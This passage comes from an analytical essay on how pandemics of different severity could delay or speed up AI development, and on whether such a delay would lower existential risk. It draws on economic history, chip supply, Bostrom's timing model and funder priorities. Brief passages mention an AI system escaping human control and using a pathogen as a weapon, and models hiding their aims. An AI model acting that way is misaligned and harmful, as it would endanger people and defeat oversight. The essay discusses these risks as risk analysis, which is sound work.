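| Mass-mortality | Chip production, repairs, then electricity in some regions | A few data centres that governments protect | Several years or more |

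A pathogen that mostly killed people of working age could delay AI development as much as a deadlier one that mostly killed old people. A 1918-scale pandemic could also cause a longer delay if it were worst in Taiwan than if it were worst in California.

### What happened to AI from 2020 to 2022

COVID-19 did not noticeably slow AI. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), an annual survey of the field, found that private investment and hiring in AI grew in 2020. Total investment, including acquisitions and public share offerings, rose 40% to $67.9 billion, according to Stanford HAI. Tech Brew's *AI investment more than doubled to $93.5 billion in 2021* (2022) reports that private investment more than doubled in 2021. However, the United States had its first recorded drop in AI hiring, which Stanford HAI's *The 2021 AI Index* (2021) interprets as a sign of a maturing industry.

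Technical progress continued as well. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, though it must have done most of the work before the lockdowns. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting protein structures that November, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two years later. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Demand for computing rose in 2020 as people worked and studied at home. In its *Letter to Shareholders*, TSMC reports that its revenue rose 31.4% in dollar terms that year. It shipped 12.4 million wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, up from 10.1 million in 2019, and began mass production of a new generation of chips. It also spent $17.2 billion on factories and equipment and budgeted $25 billion to $28 billion for 2021.

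Taiwan, however, recorded only seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. TSMC's results show how well chipmaking can do when a pandemic raises demand worldwide but largely misses the factories, so they are little help in predicting what would happen if a pathogen spread through Taiwan.

Other parts of the chip industry did run short. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) drew on responses from more than 150 companies and other organizations. It reported that median demand for the chips buyers named was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Buyers' typical stock of the hardest chips to get had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five, so a two- or three-week factory closure abroad could stop production in the United States. Chip factories were already running at over 90% of capacity.

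The worst shortages were in older, cheaper types of chip, used in cars, medical devices and power supplies. AI companies were mostly unaffected because their processors came from newer production lines. But data centres also need cheap chips, for example to manage power, so a longer shortage could have delayed them. Besides COVID-19, the causes of the shortages included fires, winter storms and a growth in demand for chips that had begun before the pandemic.

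COVID-19 left no visible gap in the AI industry's growth, though AI might have advanced even faster without the pandemic.

### Wages, interest rates and machines after earlier pandemics

The evidence on deadlier pandemics comes from economic history. In *Longer-run Economic Consequences of Pandemics*, Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2022) studied returns on assets in Europe since the fourteenth century. In an earlier account of the work, Jordà and colleagues used government bond yields to estimate how the natural rate of interest (the inflation-adjusted rate that keeps an economy growing steadily) changed after 15 pandemics that each killed at least 100,000 people. The rate fell by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points and stayed low for decades, while real wages rose somewhat.

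Jordà and colleagues attribute this to pandemics killing workers but leaving buildings and machines intact. Each surviving worker has more equipment, so labour becomes scarce and adding a machine brings a lower return. Frightened people may also save more. Wars destroy equipment as well as people, and VoxEU's *Longer-run economic consequences of pandemics* reports that real interest rates tended to stay high for 30 to 40 years afterwards.

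Both changes could help AI development. Low interest rates make data centres cheaper to finance, and high wages make it more profitable to automate work. But rates would be low partly because investors saw fewer good uses for their money, and AI companies would benefit only if investors still expected AI to be profitable.

The pattern has been weaker in modern times. Marginal Revolution's *Longer-run economic consequences of pandemics* (2020) objects that no comparable stagnation followed the 1918 influenza. In 2020 Jordà and colleagues wrote that COVID-19 might have a smaller effect because medicine had improved, most victims had already retired, and governments were borrowing heavily. They still expected real interest rates to stay low, but rates rose sharply from 2022 as central banks fought inflation.

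Studies of the 1918 influenza pandemic find real but mostly short-lived economic damage. Robert Barro and colleagues estimated that it reduced output by about 6% in a typical country. *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2022) found that the disease harmed American business and that measures such as closing schools and theatres did not add to the harm. Critics replied that the cities with the strictest measures had already been growing faster. If Correia and colleagues are right, leaving an outbreak uncontrolled would do little to help AI companies.

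The evidence on wages in 1918 is mixed. Thomas Garrett found that manufacturing wages grew faster in the American states where more people died. In Sweden, Martin Karlsson and colleagues found more poverty and lower returns on capital, but no clear effect on earnings. The First World War complicates all these comparisons because it took workers away in the same years.

The Black Death is the usual example of a pandemic that encouraged the use of labour-saving machinery. English real wages did not fall back to their pre-plague level until the seventeenth century at the earliest, according to work by Gregory Clark described in *Plagued by dear labour*. It also cites the Oxford historian James Belich, who argues that scarce labour encouraged people to invent ways of saving it. Printing may be an example. In Marketplace's *Pandemics, plagues and innovation in history* (2021), the historian Patrick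 Wyman suggests that expensive scribes gave people a reason to seek ways to mass-produce books.

*What does the Black Death teach us about development?* (World Economic Forum, 2014) summarises the economist Robert Allen's argument that high wages and cheap energy produced the Industrial Revolution, because its machines paid for themselves only where workers were expensive. Allen attributes the high wages partly to the plague.

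Clark's own findings point to a weaker conclusion. *Microbes and Markets* used English wages and prices from 1210 to 1800 to test whether the economy became more efficient after the plague. Surprisingly, it did, but the gain disappeared when the population grew again in the sixteenth century. Landowners could also respond to scarce labour without inventing anything. Many in England switched from crops to sheep, which need fewer workers, and landlords east of the Elbe forced free peasants into serfdom.

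Timing is a bigger problem in applying this history to AI. Gutenberg's press came about a century after the plague and the Industrial Revolution about four centuries after it, while some heads of AI companies expect transformative AI within a few years. Labour shortages lead to automation fastest when the machines already exist. In the American South, for example, the Mississippi flood of 1927 drove many Black farm workers away, and Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu found that landowners in the flooded counties then mechanised more than those in similar counties nearby. AI agents that can do office work are already on sale, so employers after a pandemic would be more like those landowners than medieval ones.

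### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows how a slowdown becomes a delay. Its starting pace comes from current estimates, and everything about the pandemic is invented.

Researchers often measure AI progress in effective compute, which *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) defines as the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Training compute grows about fivefold a year. For the yearly growth in efficiency, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all between roughly threefold and fourfold, while Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If efficiency grows threefold a year, effective compute grows about 15-fold, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

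If a pandemic reduced the pace to 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for 18 months, AI would advance by 0.75 orders of magnitude instead of 1.8. The shortfall of 1.05 equals ten and a half months of normal progress. With Ho's tenfold figure, the normal pace would be 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, but the delay would be the same if the pandemic cut that pace by the same proportion. The delay therefore depends less on the dispute about algorithms than on how deep and long the slowdown is.

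Events afterwards can affect the delay even more. The table shows the final delay to a milestone that AI would otherwise have reached one, two or five years after the pandemic began.

| Pace after the slowdown | Due after 1 year | Due after 2 years | Due after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 a year (catching up) | About 10 months | About 7 months | None |
| 1.2 a year (normal) | 10.5 months | 10.5 months | 10.5 months |
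| 0.9 a year (lasting damage) | 12 months | 16 months | 28 months |

Companies could catch up most easily if chips had kept arriving while researchers were ill, because they could use the stockpiled chips later. If the factories had stopped, companies would have no spare chips. Extra chips also bring diminishing returns. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that a company has to quadruple its research computing to double its pace. If that is right, raising the pace from 1.2 to 1.5 would take about 56% more research computing than the company would otherwise have had, which would be hard to finance in a damaged economy.

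Lasting damage to chip supply or investment would be more serious than a sharp interruption. Whitfill and colleagues calculated the effect of slower growth in computing power using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028 for reasons unrelated to a pandemic. With that slowdown, AI that can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

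Those long delays depend on the assumption that computing power, not research labour, limits progress. If AI agents could make rapid advances with the chips companies already have, a chip shortage would cause a much shorter delay.

### A speed-up or a delay of years

A COVID-scale pandemic could speed AI up because it would increase demand for automation without destroying the capacity to supply it. *Economic World Model* (2026) simulated an economy in which people worked 8% fewer hours than planned for one year. Wages rose 4.5% and output fell 3.3%, then output grew 5.2% the next year once hours had recovered. Employers in that economy would have had a reason to automate and, soon afterwards, the money to do it. The size of the shock was an input to the simulation, and all the simulated workers came back.

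If a pandemic struck in 2027, employers could give some of their absent staff's work to AI agents, whereas in 2020 most could respond only with video calls and overtime. Many might keep the agents when their staff returned. The extra revenue would help AI companies buy chips, and governments that wanted vaccines quickly might pay for more chips. This would probably speed up AI development only modestly, since chip supply already limits how fast the industry can grow.

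None of this would help much if a pandemic killed 15% of the world's people. Employers would be desperate for workers, but many would have no customers, and AI companies could not get more chips without working factories, however high demand was. A new factory takes about four years to build even when builders, machines and money are available. Existing chips would gradually fail, and a government might take the best ones for its own use. It could use them to keep one large AI project going, shortening the delay for that country while most others fell much further behind.

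Recovery would still be faster than the original development of AI. Copies of model weights, research papers and chip designs would survive in many places. Engineers would have to rebuild supply chains and train successors to the people who had died, but they would not have to rediscover how to train a frontier model.

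## Whether a delay caused by mass death would make AI safer

A pandemic could delay AI only by killing or disabling an enormous number of people. Whether the delay would make AI safer is a question about consequences, like whether the Black Death raised wages. Even if the delay did make AI safer, that would not be a reason to welcome a pandemic or do less to prevent one. Governments and companies that want more time can agree to slow down instead.

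An agreed pause would also allow better use of the time than a pandemic, because companies would stop training more capable models while safety researchers kept working, with access to chips and the newest models. A pandemic would take people away from both kinds of work, so its effect on safety depends on how much it slows safety research compared with the rest of AI development.

In the earlier illustration, AI development ran at about 42% of its normal pace for 18 months, so AI reached each later level of ability ten and a half months late. If safety research ran at 80% of its normal pace during those 18 months, researchers would have done about seven months' more safety work by the time AI reached a given level than without the pandemic. If safety research also fell to 42%, the delay would have added no safety work. If it stopped completely, researchers would have done seven and a half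 months' less safety work by that point, despite the delay.

An agreed pause can also be timed for when it would improve safety most. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to speed up once a company has built AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as people) but has not yet released it. Researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with the work, rather than studying only weaker systems. Bostrom assumes very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and slower progress after that. A company or government could choose to wait at that point, but a pandemic would probably happen earlier, when a month's delay would improve safety less.

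### What extra time could buy

The hope behind any delay is that alignment research will make progress before the most dangerous systems arrive. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) estimates how much that progress would reduce the risk. McAleese guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. McAleese also guessed that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point, but hoped only that these guesses were within a factor of ten of the truth.

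If governments kept extending DNA screening and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention while AI progress stalled, the world would also be better prepared by the time dangerous models were developed. But a severe pandemic could delay that work more than it delayed AI.

A delay of decades would change much more than a delay of a year or two. In one scenario in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, AI research is not fully automated until 2045. By then, people working on AI safety have had 20 more years to understand the problem and raise money, though they may lack good ways to spend it, and China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

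### State risk and step risk

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from a one-time transition, such as building the first superintelligent AI, and generally does not depend on how long the transition takes. Delaying AI prolongs exposure to state risks, but it lowers the step risk only if people become better prepared.

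In the same book, Bostrom imagines a lever that changes how fast technology and political institutions develop without changing the pace of daily life. Someone worried mainly about state risk should speed development up, provided that a safer era lies ahead, while someone worried mainly about step risk should ask which speed would leave humanity better prepared. In 2014, Bostrom thought state risk was low enough that a decade's delay would add little danger, and that the extra preparation could help a good deal.

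Bostrom also considers a device that speeds up everything, and concludes that it would change only the dates. A pandemic that slowed AI, safety research and lawmaking by the same proportion would be close to the reverse of this case. Humanity would reach the transition later and no better prepared, and would face more state risk in the meantime because asteroids and natural diseases would threaten it at the same rate as before.

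Extra years are most useful for problems that people solve by experience, such as learning to avoid war. In 2014, Bostrom thought that controlling a superintelligent AI would depend more on insight, so the amount of good thinking done beforehand would matter more than the number of years. A pandemic would add years but kill some of the people who do that thinking. Experience probably matters more now than it did then, because researchers can observe how capable AI systems misbehave, but they need working laboratories to learn from what they see.

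In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) show mathematically that if the danger at any moment depends only on the level of technology, moving through the dangerous levels faster reduces the total risk or leaves it unchanged. Stopping forever at a dangerous level makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

The result can differ if the danger comes from developing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the yearly risk is proportional to the pace of development raised to some power. If the power is one, halving the pace halves the yearly risk but doubles the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If the power is two, halving the pace halves the total risk. Slower development is therefore safer in itself only if the power is above one, for example because running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after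 another.

Their model also gives a reason to expect less caution after a pandemic. A society that chooses its safety policy well gives up more consumption for safety as it grows richer, because extra consumption matters less to it and its future is worth more. A pandemic would leave many survivors poorer and less hopeful, so they would tend to give up less for safety. They might still spend heavily on preventing another pandemic, but they would have less left to spend on a danger they had not yet experienced, such as AI.

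### Hardware overhang

Hardware overhang is computing power that accumulates while companies hold back AI training and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when training resumes. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, such a jump could be dangerous because people would have less time to respond and would find it harder to limit how much hardware an AI system could reach. Cheap computing would also give small projects a better chance of building powerful AI, and Bostrom expects them to be less careful.

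The idea has little historical support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found none, though a comment on the essay suggests the growth of the US navy between the world wars as a possible exception.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that AI progress depends on several inputs, any of which can hold it back. A sharp jump is much more likely if a pause stops one input while the others continue. A reply points out that chips would keep improving. If each new generation provided four times as much computing for the same money, three generations would provide 64 times as much.

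A severe pandemic would probably leave less overhang than a ban on training, because it would disrupt chip factories, construction and investment as well as research. Algorithms might also stop improving. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing, so a company that could not expand its computing would have fewer new methods to use later.

A milder pandemic that leaves the factories running is more worrying. Suppose a government reserves most large data centres for vaccine research for a year while new chips keep arriving. When the emergency ends, AI companies get the old chips back and the new ones at the same time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies two relevant questions, whether companies could quickly enlarge their training runs and whether the restriction would end suddenly. The government could reduce the danger by returning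 the data centres in stages, though companies that had lost a year's revenue would press to get them all back at once.

### Lost researchers and new leaders

AI agents could make up for lost staff better in capability research than in safety research. Agents do best on work that software can check, such as making a program run faster or raising a model's test score. It is harder to check automatically whether a model is hiding its aims. If half of a company's staff were ill, agents might keep many capability experiments going while work on the main safety questions stalled until people returned. This is only a tendency, since some safety work is easy to measure and some capability research is not.

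A pandemic that hit some companies or countries harder than others could also change which one leads in AI. The new leader might be more careful than the old one, but it might also have got ahead by releasing models without waiting for its sick evaluators to recover. A careful company with a long lead can use part of it to run extra tests, which Bostrom considers one of the more attractive kinds of pause. If a pandemic removed that lead, the company could no longer do this without falling behind.

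### Pressure to recover through AI

After a pandemic, people would want AI to replace lost workers, restore growth and prevent another outbreak. Bostrom's 2026 paper can help assess whether they would have good reason to hurry. It considers only the interests of people now alive. Its simplest model assumes that they would live about 40 more years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if it went well. On those assumptions, building superintelligence at once would give them a higher life expectancy than never building it, even if it had a 96% chance of killing everyone.

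Waiting could still be better than building it at once. In Bostrom's model the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

where p is the chance that AI would kill everyone if released today, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that chance, m is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and n is the death rate with it. If p is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about 9.4 years.

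If people then expected a pandemic like that of 1918 every ten years, the yearly death rate would rise from 2.5% to about 2.8%, and the best delay would fall only to about 8.5 years. Doubling the death rate, which would take nearly one such pandemic every year, would shorten the best delay to about 4.3 years. Fear of further pandemics is therefore a fairly weak reason to hurry, even in a model that gives future generations no weight. A frightened government might disagree, especially if it thought the next attack would destroy its own country.

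In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Anyone who cares about future generations would accept much less risk of extinction than the paper's model allows. Bostrom deliberately left future generations out and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

The paper also lists ways a pause could backfire, including a recession that makes people see the world as a fight over limited resources. A pandemic could have the same effect. Kristian Blickle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that German cities with more influenza deaths from 1918 to 1920 gave a larger share of their votes to right-wing extremists, including the Nazis, in 1932 and 1933. Germany had also been through a lost war, hyperinflation and a depression, so influenza can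 explain only a small part of this vote. But if a pandemic did make voters more hostile to foreigners and minorities, the governments they elected could be in power when transformative AI arrived. An AI system that reliably obeyed such a government would be well aligned with its operators but still very dangerous to other people.

### Collapse and recovery

In the mass-mortality band, the delay could last years, or decades if national governments and supply chains collapsed. Writers who have studied collapse mostly expect humanity to recover. In a 2020 essay, Luisa Rodriguez judged that a catastrophe that killed half the world's people but left infrastructure and the climate intact would be extremely unlikely to lead to extinction within about a generation. A pandemic is closer to this case than a nuclear war, because it leaves roads, libraries and power stations standing. In *What We Owe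 the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that civilisation would probably recover even if 99% of people died. His main worry is that survivors who had to industrialise again would find much of the easily reached coal gone.

After recovering, humanity would approach the AI transition again, possibly with different values. MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, so a society that rebuilt over centuries might not share today's moral views. Whether its values would be worse depends partly on how today's compare with the range that history could have produced. They would probably be worse if today's are unusually good, and better if today's are unusually bad.

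This argument applies only to a collapse that lasts for generations. If 15% of people died, most survivors would have grown up before the pandemic, so fear and grief would affect AI policy more than new values would.

Those reactions can be ugly. During the Black Death, Christians in many towns accused Jews of poisoning wells, and in February 1349 a mob in Strasbourg murdered hundreds of them. But Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama found that towns with higher plague mortality were less likely to persecute their Jewish communities, perhaps because survivors depended more on them economically. A catastrophe can also strengthen concern for strangers. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, three years after the Second World War. These cases are too varied to show whether survivors of a pandemic would generally be crueller or kinder.

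AI would complicate recovery in a way without close historical parallel, because someone could copy an old model and run it on surviving chips without knowing its faults. Papers about those faults would probably survive too, but readers would need expertise to apply them, and people with more urgent problems would have to keep testing models before release.

### The break-even condition

A delay reduces the total risk of existential catastrophe only if it lowers AI risk by more than the annual background risk multiplied by the years of delay. AI risk here means the step risk of the transition, and background risk means the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from anything else. The table assumes an AI risk of 10% without the pandemic. All the figures are illustrative, and adding the risks together is accurate enough when they are this small.

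| Delay | Background risk per year | Cost of waiting | AI risk after the delay | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.1% | 0.3 points | 9% | Gain of 0.7 points |
| 3 years | 0.1% | 0.3 points | 12% | Loss of 2.3 points |
| 3 years | 0.5% | 1.5 points | 9% | Loss of 0.5 points |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 9.5% | Gain of 0.4 points |

A background risk of 0.1% a year is close to what the philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). His figures for all risks except AI add up to about 9% over the next century, or a little under 0.1% a year. Engineered pandemics account for about 0.03% a year of that. McAleese calculates from Ord's figures that natural dangers such as asteroids add only about 0.0001% a year.

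The background risk could be higher than Ord thinks. *Superintelligence 27* reports an argument by Kenzi Amodei, which starts from the fact that we see no sign of other civilisations among roughly 10²² visible stars. Something must prevent nearly all of those stars from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. If humanity has yet to face that obstacle, it is probably not a runaway AI, because such an AI would also spread visibly. Other dangers would then deserve more attention. But humanity may already have passed the obstacle, for example if life almost never begins, so the argument does not support any particular yearly figure for the risk.

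The loss from a short delay, at 0.1% a year, is much smaller than the uncertainty about AI risk. If each year of alignment research lowers AI risk by one percentage point, as McAleese estimates, a three-year delay would easily be worthwhile, provided the research continued normally. If the true value were ten times lower, at the low end of McAleese's range, the gain would only equal the loss. After a pandemic, a faster race or less careful developers could easily add more than a point to AI risk. Whether a delay of a year or two made AI safer would therefore depend mostly on how people used it.

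A long collapse is much harder to justify by this test. If survivors faced a background risk of 0.5% a year for 20 years, that risk would add up to nearly ten percentage points. The delay would have to remove almost all of the original AI risk to offset it.

The condition also assumes that a successful AI transition ends the background risk. If the transition doesn't end that risk, humanity faces it whether AI arrives early or late, and delay does less harm than the table shows.

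### Whether advanced AI would end the danger from biology

The main argument for hurrying to develop advanced AI after a pandemic would be that nothing else could prevent a worse one. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) rejects this argument. It claims that nobody can yet make a pathogen that would kill everyone, because science has not advanced far enough, but that AI will speed up science in general. If AI produced a century of progress in ten years, a malicious scientist could learn how to make such a pathogen by 2036, even if every AI model refused to help directly.

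The essay also casts doubt on whether superintelligent AI would remove the danger in an acceptable way. To ensure that nobody misused advanced biology, AI would have to control scientific research so completely that people were no longer in charge. A shorter interval between AI that speeds up biology and AI that can stop every attack would reduce biological risk, but it would also leave researchers less time to work on alignment.

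Critics of the essay object that it assumes AI will speed up dangerous research without equally helping the people who manage the danger. One cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find security flaws in software, and argues that defenders with a small head start can fix them first. Another is less confident about biology, where nobody knows whether defence will win, and thinks American defences against pandemics have weakened since COVID-19. The comparison with software is limited because vaccinating people takes longer than installing a patch.

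The critic who doubts biological defences still objects that the essay holds AI to a stricter standard than other technologies. The critic guesses that the internet at least quadrupled the risk from malicious work on pathogens by making information, equipment and collaborators easier to find, yet few people would have shut it down for that reason. The comparison shows that a technology can be worth having even if it raises biological risk, but not that faster AI would lower that risk, which is the claim the essay disputes.

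A third critic accepts most of the essay's analysis but thinks governments can do more than speed AI up or slow it down. They could direct AI towards monitoring outbreaks, looking for early signs of an attack and warning officials about new dangers. The critic expects these measures to give people more time but not to end the danger, and recognises that better surveillance would need checks against abuse.

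If the essay is right, the effect of a pandemic on biological risk depends on which part of AI development it delays. Suppose that without a pandemic the dangerous period would begin in three years, when AI had sped up biology enough, and end in eight, when defences had caught up. If the pandemic delayed both dates by two years, the period would still last five years. If it delayed only the defences, the period would last seven years. At an existential risk of 0.5% a year, the total would rise from 2.5% to 3.5%. But if the pandemic also persuaded governments to install better air filtration and screen every DNA order, the yearly risk might fall to 0.3%. The total over seven years would then be 2.1%, lower than the 2.5% without a pandemic.

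## Whether AI strategists should give biosecurity more weight

If a pandemic would change the AI transition, people who allocate money and effort to AI risk may have their own reason to care about biosecurity. Everyone else also has reason to prevent a pandemic, because it would kill many people and there is a small chance it would kill everybody. Those general reasons would hold even if nobody ever built transformative AI, and they already justify a great deal of work. For example, halving a 5% chance of 250 million deaths saves about six million lives on average. The dispute is about how much weight to add for the effect on AI.

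### Pandemics as a risk factor

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord defines an existential risk factor as something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one directly. He calls something that lowers that chance a security factor, according to the reference entry *existential risk factor*. His main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He guesses that ruling out such a war this century might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk, which he puts at about one in six. A tenth of that total is more than a percentage point.

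The same event can be both a direct risk and a risk factor. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* uses the example of climate change, and a pandemic is another. It could kill everyone, or it could kill 3% of people and leave the rest to handle AI badly. Anyone adding up the risks has to keep these cases apart, because a pandemic with no survivors cannot also disrupt the AI transition. If the pandemic comes first, the total is

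total risk = r + e(1 − r) + s × d

where r is the chance of an AI catastrophe without a pandemic, e is the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone, s is the chance of a pandemic that people survive, and d is the change that a survivable pandemic makes to the chance of an AI catastrophe. The last term, s × d, is the indirect risk.

Suppose a survivable pandemic has a 5% chance of happening before transformative AI, and would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points, from 10% to 12%. The indirect risk from the pandemic is then 5% of two points, or 0.1 points. Halving the chance of the pandemic would reduce this risk by 0.05 points, a one in 2,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe.

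Those figures are illustrative, and 5% may be too high. According to *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, forecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament gave median estimates of a 4% to 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of people by 2100. Spread evenly, that is only about 0.5% to 1.3% a decade.

The pandemic must also cause the two points, not just correlate with them. A world that is careless with biotechnology is probably careless with AI too, so AI catastrophes might be more common in worlds that have had an engineered pandemic even if the pandemic didn't cause them. Preventing the pandemic would then not reduce the carelessness or make AI any safer.

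Another possible error is to count the same deaths under both headings. 80,000 Hours warns that an AI system that escaped human control could use a pathogen to threaten or weaken humanity. Defences against pathogens would help in that case, but it belongs under AI catastrophe, and someone who has already included it in r should not also add it to e.

The indirect risk should matter most to people who dismissed biosecurity because they thought a pandemic was very unlikely to cause extinction. 80,000 Hours cites researchers' estimates of that extinction risk ranging from just over one in 10,000 to one in 100 over the next century, or between 0.001 and 0.1 points a decade if spread evenly. A measure that halved the risk of pandemics of every size for ten years would therefore save between 0.0005 and 0.05 points directly. If d is about two points, the measure would also save 0.05 points indirectly,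 which equals the direct benefit at the high end of that range and is 100 times the direct benefit at the low end.

### When the effect could go either way

A pandemic might instead lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, for instance by leading to compulsory testing of AI models or a useful delay. The value of preventing a pandemic then depends on the average of its possible effects, weighted by their likelihood. The table uses the same 5% chance of a pandemic.

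| Chance that AI risk rises | Size of the rise | Size of the fall | Average change | Effect of halving the pandemic's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 points | None | Up 2 points | Saves 0.05 points |
| 60% | 2 points | 2 points | Up 0.4 points | Saves 0.01 points |
| 50% | 2 points | 2 points | None | None |
| 40% | 2 points | 2 points | Down 0.4 points | Adds 0.01 points |
| 50% | 4 points | 1 point | Up 1.5 points | Saves about 0.04 points |

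Moving from certainty to 60% confidence removes four-fifths of the benefit, and at 40% the effect on AI counts slightly against prevention. Even then, the lives saved by preventing a pandemic would outweigh the added AI risk. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone alive, an extra 0.01 percentage points of risk would mean about 830,000 expected deaths, while halving the pandemic's chance would save six million lives. People who give great weight to future generations could reach a different total, but they would be relying on a guess about whether a small effect is positive or negative, and nobody could reasonably leave millions of people exposed to a pandemic because of that guess.

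One response to this uncertainty is to drop the indirect argument. If nobody can tell whether a pandemic would make AI safer or more dangerous, the best estimate of d may be close to zero, and effort is better spent on work known to reduce risk. Ord takes a similar view of economic growth. *The Precipice* lists global stagnation as a likely risk factor, but some kinds of stagnation might lower existential risk by slowing dangerous technology. Ord did not know whether slightly faster growth would help or hurt humanity's chances of survival, and he thought the effect would be small compared with that of working on the risks directly.

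The opposing response is that prevention is still worth something at even odds because bad outcomes are harder to reverse than good ones. This holds only if irreversibility makes the rises in the table larger than the falls. Both are changes in the chance of a permanent catastrophe, so a two-point fall prevents as much irreversible harm as a two-point rise causes. In the last row, where the possible rise is four points and the possible fall is one, prevention lowers AI risk on average whenever the chance of a rise is above 20%.

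Some evidence supports that kind of imbalance, with larger rises than falls, but it doesn't establish a particular ratio. The most likely benefit of a pandemic is strict regulation of AI in biology. This would do little about misalignment, and a later government could discard it, as Trump's did with the 2024 policy on risky research. Governments could also pass better AI laws without a pandemic. Distrust between the United States and China, a war, or the loss of experienced officials would be harder to undo. But good effects can last too, as the health boards of the Italian cities did, and state control of AI could be good or bad.

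Severity probably also affects whether a pandemic raises or lowers AI risk. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a COVID-scale pandemic that lowers AI risk by half a point, because it frightens governments without disabling them, and a 1% chance of a much deadlier one that raises it by four points. In expectation, the milder pandemic lowers AI risk by 0.02 points and the deadlier one raises it by 0.04. Someone interested only in AI would then get the most from measures against the deadliest pandemics, such as protective equipment for the workers who keep power stations and food supplies running. Those measures would reduce AI risk even if the average effect of all pandemics on it were zero.

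### Where funders and advisers stand

80,000 Hours has ranked AI and catastrophic pandemics among the most important problems since 2016. Its January 2026 ranking, reprinted in Small Wars Journal (2026), puts power-seeking AI systems first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (80,000 Hours, 2025) explains that the organisation had given more space to AI because artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030. The organisation calls this a significant bet, since AI progress could stall or the risks could be smaller than it thinks.

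Its guide to pandemics calls them "somewhat less pressing" than advanced AI, but probably not massively so. It thinks AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe and is also more neglected. In favour of biosecurity, it points out that experts agree much more about what to do. The guide also mentions that AI may make pandemics more likely, that an AI system could use a pathogen as a weapon, and that the two fields need similar policy skills. None of these points covers how an earlier pandemic would affect AI politics, so that indirect risk would add to the guide's case.

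Large funders increasingly support both AI work and biosecurity. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker with programmes on AI and on pandemics, invited new biosecurity proposals in spring 2026, citing rapid progress in AI as a main reason. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to put $25 billion into life sciences and what it calls AI resilience, has made engineered pandemics one of its first four resilience priorities. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says the foundation will favour defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These funders are mainly responding to the danger that AI will help someone cause a pandemic, which would be a reason to spend the money even if a pandemic had no effect on later AI development.

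Some people who model AI risk have asked AI funders to give more weight to dangers such as engineered pandemics. In 2023, one group estimated a 12% chance of an existential catastrophe related to AI, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. About half of that risk came from people losing control of an AI system, and the rest came from other routes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics that AI had made worse. The group concluded that a funder concerned mainly with misalignment was neglecting a danger of about the same size. However, it used a single guess for each input, some from public forecasting websites, and had not tested these guesses thoroughly. The second half of the risk also covers much more than pandemics, so the estimate does not show that biosecurity deserves as much money as alignment.

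The group also estimated an 11% chance of a recoverable catastrophe that did not involve loss of control. If each such catastrophe raised the later chance of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points, this indirect risk would add only about 0.2 points to the 12%. Many of these events would also happen after the AI transition had begun, too late to affect its early stages.

Others hold that misalignment deserves nearly all additional effort. According to Zaremba, the early OpenAI team believed that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, though he now calls alignment "only one part of the puzzle". The view is easiest to defend if one accepts the premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, although their own remedy is to stop building it. If that premise is right,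 a pandemic could hardly make AI much more dangerous, and people saved by reducing biological risk would later be killed by AI.

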